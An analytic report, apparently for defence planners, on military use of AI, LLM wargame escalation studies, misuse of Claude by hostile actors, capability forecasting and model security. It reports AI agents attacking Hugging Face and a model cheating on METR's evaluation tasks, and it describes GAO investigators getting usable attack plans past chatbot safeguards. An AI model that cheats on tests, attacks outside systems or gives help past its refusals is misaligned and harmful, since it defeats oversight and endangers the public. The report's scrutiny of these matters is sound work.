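### The Minab school and the strikes in Somalia

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing at least 168 people, many of them children. The American military thought it was hitting a nearby Revolutionary Guards naval base, according to reports cited by GZERO Media. Further investigation found that outdated intelligence was the likely cause. A group of congressional Democrats asked for an inquiry into whether Maven was used.

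There is no public evidence that AI selected the school. It is also not publicly known whether Maven held the outdated record, whether a reviewer saw a recent image of the building, or how long he had to look at it. Bade thinks people have been too quick to blame AI for human error. He may be right about Minab, but human error and AI could both have contributed. A system that ranks targets from a database will pass on an old entry unless something checks it, and faster than a clerk would. AI could also help catch such errors, since a program that compared every entry with this month's satellite images might detect a playground.

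Shabibi concludes that civilian harm in Somalia increased after the introduction of AI, and that there is no evidence that AI reduced it, although advocates say AI targeting spares civilians by making strikes more precise. The United States had been fighting Al Shabaab there with raids and drone strikes for over a decade when Maven arrived. Maven's developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

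The second conclusion is easier to defend than any claim that Maven caused the increase. The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't compare those strikes with the rest. Other things changed too. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia, and the number of strikes rose. More strikes can kill more civilians in total even if each strike becomes more accurate. For example, if 10 strikes kill 10 civilians and 40 later strikes kill 20, deaths double while the average per strike halves. To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would have to compare strikes made with and without it, under the same rules and against similar targets.

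Counts of the dead also differ. US Africa Command has confirmed only six civilian deaths from its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars lists 103 incidents that may have killed up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*. Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* explains that the command accepts responsibility only on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not responsible. If ten separate deaths were reported, and each report had a 40% chance of being true and due to American forces, the official count would be zero, although the best estimate would be four. Any claim that AI has made strikes safer therefore depends heavily on whose count it uses.

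### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was one of four American AI companies that signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with the Pentagon in July 2025. In negotiations, it asked to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans from the military's use of Claude. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, Anthropic thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

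The Pentagon refused, and on 27 February 2026, hours before the attack on Iran, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using its products. The military kept using Claude in the war because the administration had allowed six months to phase it out. The *Washington Post* reported that commanders depended on Claude so much that the government would have used its legal powers to keep it if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it.

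Hegseth had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California found the first designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the rulings differed because of the motive each law requires. The California court held that the first law applies only to a company that means harm, while the appeals court held that the second needs only a reasonable concern about risk.

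The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The judges thought it reasonable to fear that the model might refuse to help during a battle. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed model.

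Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to accept, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

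By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. It isn't clear from those agreements which model, if any, has replaced Claude in Maven. The six-month phase-out should have ended in late August, and in September Ceder (2026) wrote in *Iran used Claude to target US Navy in Middle East, Anthropic says* that the military had severed ties with Anthropic.

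Whoever wins, the dispute shows the risk of relying on one commercial model. Contractors said removing Claude would take months, and another model may rank the same evidence differently even if it scores as well on benchmarks. A military that buys decision support should test a second model in advance, on the same past cases it used to test the first. It should also keep staff who can prepare targets without any model, since a supplier can fail for technical as well as political reasons.

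### Models in simulated crises

American commanders used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026). Of these uses, simulating battles is the closest to what researchers have studied, which involves putting language models into invented crises and recording whether the models make matters worse.

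In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an experiment in which copies of the same model ran eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening talks to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, which began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack, and weighted each action by its severity. All five models escalated to some degree, often suddenly and without clear cause. They tended to build up arms even in the calm scenario, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 that lacked the usual training to follow instructions and behave safely, and no sensible military would use that version unmodified.

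That experiment had no human players for comparison. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national-security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models chose broadly the same course of action as the experts but differed on many individual choices, and their level of violence depended on the model and the instructions. When the researchers had a model play out the discussion within a team, the simulated advisers agreed with one another far too easily. Describing them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander could therefore not have relied on these models to anticipate disagreements among his staff. All these models are now obsolete, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

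Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in a 2026 study. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, and chose a public signal and an action, which didn't have to match the signal. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose to give in. GPT-5.2 was restrained when the game had no fixed end but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

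Ninety-five per cent of 21 games is 20 games. If the games were independent, the true rate under Payne's rules would very probably be above 76%. That is high, but those rules included random accidents that made some actions more severe than the model had chosen.

Small changes in how a language model is used can greatly affect its advice. In 2025 Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter repeated the design of an earlier wargame with two simple changes that a user without technical skill could make, and escalation fell substantially. They argue that calls to keep language models out of national security are premature. But their result also means that a careless or hurried user may get more aggressive advice than a careful one from the same model. A military that adopts instructions to reduce escalation should set them centrally and retest them whenever the model changes.

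It is doubtful how well these games predict the advice a model would give in a real crisis. In most of them the model plays the head of state and nobody can overrule it, while a real adviser writes for people who have their own views and a lot to lose. The researchers also limit which actions the model can choose. A model trained on thousands of war novels and strategy papers may recognise that it is in a nuclear game and play accordingly. The models in Maven mostly sort intelligence and rank targets, which is a different task from deciding whether to start a war.

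These objections are strong reasons not to read the 95% as a forecast, but they don't show that the advice would be safe. Real nuclear crises are too rare to check a simulation against, and human wargames have much the same problem. The most useful finding is that a deadline or a few sentences of instruction can change a model's behaviour so much, because a real crisis has deadlines and someone has to write the model's instructions. A better test would randomly choose which staffs in a military exercise get a model's advice, and have experts judge all the plans without knowing which staffs had it.

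### An adviser for the other side

Hostile forces can use the same commercial models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an actor linked to Iran used Claude to develop targeting recommendations against American naval forces in the Middle East.

Mint's *US-Iran war* quotes details of how the actor, with Claude's help, wrote a program that compiled "targeting handbooks" from public information. The handbooks contained a list of American personnel taken from the captions of military photographs, the codes that ships and aircraft broadcast to identify themselves, scripts for searching commercial satellite images, and a list of websites that revealed the movements of naval ships. The actor also had Claude catalogue known security flaws in ships' satellite terminals, communications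 equipment and industrial controls.

Anthropic banned the account and passed the information to the authorities. It said it was unclear whether any Iranian operation had used the material, according to National Herald's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*. Iran attacked and damaged the headquarters of the American Fifth Fleet in Bahrain, but the base's location has been public for decades, so the attack is not evidence that the handbooks worked.

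Handbooks of this kind are more useful against bases than against ships. A warship moving at 30 knots covers about 55 kilometres an hour, so six hours after a website reports its position it could be anywhere within 333 kilometres. To hit it, the attacker needs a fresh position from a drone, radar or satellite. But a list of names and routines stays useful for months, and could help someone deceive or follow a sailor ashore.

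Iran could have collected all of this without AI, since the material was public, but the model saved it labour. One of Anthropic's own tests gives an idea of how much. Models had to link invented social-media accounts that belonged to the same person and judge who was of interest. A typical case had about 37,000 words, which would take a person about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview delivered its full assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were computer-generated and not fully realistic, so the test is better evidence about speed than accuracy.

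Another test asked models where each of 6,000 real photographs was taken. Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had a median error of 385. The two models were much closer in the share of photographs they placed within a kilometre, 23.7% for Mythos Preview and 16.7% for Kimi, and that share matters more to somebody who wants to find a particular person. If a ship's crew posted a hundred photographs, an adversary using Kimi, which no company can switch off, could expect to place about 17 of them within a kilometre. This estimate holds only if the crew's pictures are as easy to place as ordinary holiday photographs, and pictures of open sea are harder.

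The same report describes a case closer to Maven. A researcher in China used Claude to build a suite of about 16 modules for suppressing an opponent's air defences. The suite analysed radars, missile sites and command posts, ranked them by value and vulnerability, and assigned aircraft to jam them over multi-day campaigns. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. He also connected the software to a model on his own network, so banning his accounts may not have stopped the work. Anthropic thinks he had links to Chinese military research institutions, but it doesn't say that any armed force uses the suite.

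Outsiders can't check these accounts, as with Anthropic's 2025 report on Chinese espionage. The company also has reason to play down what it missed, and it can see only how its own model is used. A planner should therefore treat the published cases as a minimum.

A navy has several fairly cheap ways to make such handbooks less useful. It can leave names out of photo captions, delay releasing pictures from ships at sea, vary when crews come and go, and fix the catalogued flaws in its satellite terminals. It can also give its own analysts a commercial model and a week to compile a handbook on one of its bases, then remove or change whatever they find most useful.

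## Projecting a capability to a future date

Planners often have to pay for a defence years before it works, so they need an estimate of what AI will be able to do by then. The usual method is to assume that a measured capability will keep doubling at its recent pace. The projected date can shift by a year or more depending on the trend chosen, the reliability required or the starting value.

### Extending a trend

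If a quantity doubles at a steady pace, its future value is its present value times 2 to the power of the elapsed time over the doubling time:

H = H₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here H₀ is the present value, t the elapsed time and D the doubling time. To find how long the quantity will take to reach a target H, turn the formula round:

t = D × log₂(H/H₀)

Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. To reach 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, the horizon would have to grow about 14-fold, which takes log₂(167/12) = 3.8 doublings.

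| Doubling time | Growth in a year | 167 hours at 50% success | 167 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 17-fold | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Four months | 8-fold | May 2027 | mid-2028 |
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | February 2028 | December 2029 |

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on its new set of tasks. It estimated that horizons doubled every 89 days for models since 2024 and every 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Several later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

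A trend based only on recent models reflects a change of pace sooner, but a few odd results can distort it. Published doubling times for 2024 alone range from about three months (Infobae, *Inteligencia artificial*, 2025) to about six (Greenblatt, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, 2025). Calculating the date with both a short and a long trend is safer than looking for the correct one.

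The table's last column assumes that the gap between 50% and 80% success stays at 3.4 doublings, as it was for Claude Opus 4.5. A model then needs 7.2 doublings to reach 80% success, instead of 3.8 for 50%, which delays the date by 10 months on the fastest trend and 22 months on the slowest. Changing from the fastest trend to the slowest delays the 50% date by 13 months, so the choice of success rate matters as much as the choice of trend.

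The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may have narrowed since Opus 4.5. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours and a 50% horizon of at least 16, so its gap could be as small as two doublings. Going from four hours in April 2026 to 167 hours at 80% success takes 5.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, that puts the date at January 2028 instead of mid-2028. Planners who need the 80% date should start from a measured 80% horizon when there is one.

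The starting value is also uncertain. Lee reported that METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would reach 167 hours in October 2027 if it started from the low end, and in July 2026, which has already passed, if it started from the high end.

### Checking the projection against later models

METR's update of November 2026 allows a first check of these projections. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out in September, seven months after Opus 4.6. The three doubling times in the table give horizons of about 62, 40 and 25 hours for that date. If a working week is 40 hours, the four-month doubling time matches Astra's reported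 horizon almost exactly.

This support is weaker than it looks because the figure is rounded and reached the public through two news outlets, and because METR had changed its tasks and mostly estimated how long people would need for the new ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June, fits the trends much less well. The three trends project 18 to 37 hours for that month. METR's estimate was 11 hours, below all three projections, when it counted cheating as failure, and 71 hours, above all three, when it excluded the cheating attempts. One model's result isn't enough to show which trend is right.

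A planner can still update the date with the newer figures. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes 2.1 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, a model would reach 167 hours in April 2027, a month earlier than projected from Opus 4.6 with a four-month doubling time.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time people take. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

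Growth in the time horizon did not slow after models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and o1, at 40 minutes, at least up to 12 hours, if the measurement for Opus 4.6 is about right. This matters because a trend that includes the easy stretch could exaggerate future growth. From o1 in December 2024 to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the horizon grew 18-fold, doubling every 3.4 months.

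### Success rates need a different formula

The doubling formula fails for percentages because they can't exceed 100. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. If the rate kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 92% in May 2027 and 184% in December.

Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. They rose from ln(0.23/0.77) = −1.21 to ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16, a gain of 1.05 in seven months. The same gain again would bring them to 0.89, or a 71% success rate, in May 2027. At that pace the agents would reach 80% around the end of August. With only two data points, this is a starting estimate at best.

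### Computing power, money and better methods

The trend will hold only if its causes keep growing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that developers were using four to five times as much computing power each year to train their largest models. Its researchers also estimated that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, or a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together, these estimates imply that effective computing power was growing roughly 13-fold a year.

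Methods may keep improving for a long time, but electricity supply is harder to expand. Training compute has grown faster than chip efficiency, so the power needed for the largest training runs has more than doubled each year. A 200-megawatt site whose power demand doubled every year would need 3,200 megawatts after four years, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. Developers can spread training over several sites, but they still need to find the power and pay for it.

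Suppose, for illustration, that half of each doubling comes from rising spending and half from better methods. If spending stopped growing, a four-month doubling time would become eight months, and the 3.8 doublings in the worked case would take 30 months instead of 15. A planner could watch the investment plans of the large AI companies for early signs that growth might slow.

Some spending is certainly growing too fast to last. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the median OpenAI researcher using coding agents was using over $600 worth a day at list prices by mid-August. By October, the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day. If that amount doubled every month for another year, the median researcher would be using nearly $10 million worth a day.

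Marcus thinks much of the recent progress came from better tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code. If he's right, larger training runs alone may not sustain that progress, and computing power is a less reliable guide for planners. Progress wouldn't necessarily slow, though, since developers can keep improving the tools.

### Pauses by developers

In 2026, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, it stopped other training and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own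 development?*.

If every leading developer stopped for six months and then resumed at the old pace, every projected date would move back by six months. A pause at one company delays the frontier less because its rivals keep working. A two-week pause is negligible compared with the 13 months between the fastest and slowest trends. Shelving a release delays public access more than it delays capability, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November anyway. So far, the pauses justify giving somewhat more probability to late dates, with little change to the middle of the forecast.

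### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers also use AI to build the next AI. If a better model speeds up research on its successor, each doubling may take less time than the last. The stronger form of this process, in which AI does most of the work, is called recursive self-improvement.

A simple model shows roughly how much this could matter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 3.8 doublings in the worked case take about 13 months instead of 15. If each takes 10% more time, they take about 17. For the 7.2 doublings needed at 80% success, the range widens to 21 to 39 months. A projection of a year or so is therefore fairly robust to changes in the doubling time, but a longer one is not. The accelerating version also can't hold indefinitely, because it implies an infinite time horizon after 40 months.

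The evidence that AI does useful research is mixed. In an OpenAI survey of 101 of its research staff, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their coding agents for three months. But OpenAI's specialists credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT.

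Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars for model use and computing. They dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, finished with more than half of the model budget unspent, and responded to criticism mainly by adding caveats. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Two cases is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents' records show poor judgment about what to pursue, which agrees with what OpenAI's staff say.

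### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on this kind of acceleration comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November, according to Infobae. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

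METR, as quoted by thezvi, says Anthropic gave it the test scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. Three of the unreleased models finished training between July and October. METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and that share is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

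In informal polls, staff gave a much higher figure, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. The two figures are still compatible. If 55% of the work goes 12 times faster and the rest goes at the old speed, all the work takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50 of the old time, so progress is twice as fast. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had warned in May that programmers in an earlier METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

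Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's heavy redactions to METR's full report of about 100 pages make the work harder to check. He said revealing the exact causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgment.

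According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that Anthropic's public August risk report understated the acceleration. The report said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, so the claim was narrowly true. Anthropic has since said in its stock-market listing filing that it has crossed its own threshold of two years of progress in one.

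The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the index shows a smaller speedup. Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and he argues that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast after allowing for that jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. He may be right, but the public can't use the redacted evidence to decide between 1.4 and 2.

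The comparison itself is also open to objection, because Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, and its growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding can be consistent with METR's view of training compute, because money also pays for staff, data and running agents. Another economist, Karthik Tadepalli, expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

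The index also measures tasks that are easy to grade. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it saw more data.

Planners should not halve the doubling time in response, because the recent 3.6-month figure already includes whatever help AI gave up to November, and halving it would count that help twice. The frontier as a whole has also sped up less than Anthropic has. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index shows 16.4 points of progress a year since August 2025, while Epoch's own shows 14 since late 2024. At about five points per doubling of the 80% horizon, these rates correspond to doubling times of 3.7 and 4.3 months. Planners should include a doubling time of two months or less as a fast scenario, and give it more weight if the next public models are well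 above the trend.

### Forecasts that were too slow

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI test scores. One test was MATH, a collection of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and just over 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, three years early. The forecasters slightly overestimated progress on image recognition that resists deliberate tampering, so they didn't underestimate AI on every test.

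The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 participants, including subject experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Two companies announced gold-medal scores in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggest the median expert on its newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress.

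METR's March 2025 projection of software ability also looks too slow. It predicted that models would reach a 167-hour horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. The best model at the time had a horizon of 59 minutes. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, that would have grown to about six hours by September 2026. The reported horizon of a working week is nearly seven times that.

### Forecasts that were too fast

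Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a technology that took far longer to make safe than to make work. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in June 2025, and it was small, with an employee in each car.

Some forecasts about software also overestimated the pace of progress. Greenblatt had found some of the arguments for very rapid progress in 2025 fairly compelling, and they implied a 50% horizon of about eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the tests of the time, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Greenblatt's next forecast was too low, expecting AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

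*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is harder to score. A reader replying to tdo took its accelerating curve to show an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The best model measured by then, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 32 minutes, so the curve's figure was about 7.5 times the measured value. But Mythos Preview reached four hours in April 2026, just over three months late. When a quantity grows this fast, a forecast that is only a few months off can be wrong about the value by a large factor. Planners mostly need dates, so they should measure forecasting errors in months.

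The scenario's other forecasts vary in accuracy. It predicted that research speed would double in early 2027, but METR reports that this has already happened at Anthropic, so events may be a few months ahead of the scenario on this measure. Naam, however, finds that its estimate of the length of real tasks AI can do is more than a hundred times too high. Saying that AI is "on track for AI 2027" is therefore not very informative without naming the measure.

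### Writing down a forecast

A usable forecast is about an event that other people can check. Shlegeris gives about a one-in-three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so people could disagree about whether it had happened. For the worked case, a better event is METR reporting a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours for a publicly available model, using its November 2026 tasks and counting cheating as failure.

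The planner then needs a probability for each of several dates. One way is to start from a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, with an 80% chance that the true value was between 20 and 80 hours. The doubling time could have a median of four months, with an 80% chance of being between 2.7 and 6 months. Averaging over the combinations of starting value and doubling time gives a probability for each date. The planner might also reserve a 15% probability for something that breaks the trend, such as a long pause or METR retiring the test.

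| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | 33% |
| June 2027 | 57% |
| December 2027 | 80% |
| December 2028 | 85% |

The ranges and the 15% are judgments, and another planner could reasonably choose different ones. Writing them down lets colleagues see which assumption they disagree with and how much changing it would shift the dates.

Once the forecast date has passed, the planner can score the forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the mathematical olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3% scored (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scored 0.84. Both scores are very poor, but one bad score may be bad luck. A planning team needs a few dozen scored forecasts to tell whether it tends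 to be early or late. It can collect them sooner by also forecasting small events a few months away, such as the next model's score on a hacking test.

The team should date each revision of the forecast and keep the old versions. Otherwise people will forget what they were forecasting when they approved the budget.

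## Estimating when a hostile actor will have the capability

A projection gives the date when some frontier model will first be able to do a harmful job. An attacker usually gets that ability later, and then needs time to turn it into an attack:

Threat date = frontier date + access lag + preparation time

Preparation includes learning to use the model, finding materials and recruiting people. The access lag depends mainly on whether the attacker downloads an open-weight model, opens an account with a company that hosts one, or steals a model's weights.

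The frontier date should be when a company released or demonstrated the model, which can be well before anyone publishes a test of it. AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December 2026, but GPT-6 Astra, the model that solved that simulated network, had come out in September. A planner who started counting in December would expect the threat three months too late.

### Downloading an open-weight model

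Open-weight models trail closed ones by different amounts in different fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of four months in May 2026. It gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly and six to seven months on cyber tasks.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI warns against applying these results to other capabilities, so a planner worried about biology or forged video needs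 a separate estimate.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested GLM-5.2. CAISI agreed that the model matched Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of six months, two months longer than Epoch's average.

Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosts, whose versions may perform worse.

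These lags are also backward-looking. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as the time from when a closed model first scored at least as high as the open model to the open model's release. By this measure GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51 points on the index used, and the best closed model already had 60.

A planner needs to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. That may be longer than the backward-looking lag, which measures how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now reached. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capabilities index since January. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that pace open models would need seven months to gain 8 points. The backward-looking lag was only four months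 because closed models had recently improved unusually fast. After a sudden jump like that, seven months is the better estimate.

Criminals quickly start work on new open models. Nine days after GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get it to help them.

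### Opening an account: the GAO test

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and customers can use it from the day it launches, so the access lag is zero for anything the safeguards fail to block. Developers can restrict their models' most dangerous functions to selected customers and ban hostile users, as Anthropic did with the Iran-linked user who compiled targeting handbooks.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested these safeguards in spring 2026 without telling the companies. According to MeriTalk, it randomly assigned two of four platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused some requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators still got usable information from each in less than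 12 hours of testing. The GAO published the results on 18 November.

GAO concluded that the resulting plans were largely viable. Experts it consulted confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. But the investigators had assembled the plans themselves, adding outside sources and their own experience. A novice might have got less from the same answers or failed to notice a mistake in them.

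The test was also very small. Even if the four platforms were interchangeable, four successes out of four would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%. GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test had too few trials to reach statistical significance or to compare the platforms.

Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group working without AI, so the test could not measure uplift, meaning how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other means available. RAND used such a group in a 2024 study of models that are now about three years old. Some teams planned an imaginary biological attack with a language model and the internet, and others with the internet alone. RAND found no significant difference in the viability of their plans.

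All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. OpenAI told Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*|

OpenAI told ABC News that GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT. It also told GAO that GPT-6 Astra refused the prompts that had produced the three responses OpenAI considered violations of its policies. That is encouraging, but a model that refuses those prompts may still answer new ones.

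### Stealing or copying a model

An attacker who steals a closed model's weights gets the frontier capability without the developer's filters. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
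| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicate or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | A hundred people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | A thousand people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND thought that no developer could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from national security agencies.

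Developers rarely say which security level (SL) they meet. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted it. That is roughly SL2 to SL3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommended SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks. These are the companies' own aims, and may have changed since. Until outside auditors publish better evidence, a planner should assume that a leading state can steal a frontier model soon after its release, while an ordinary gang probably can't.

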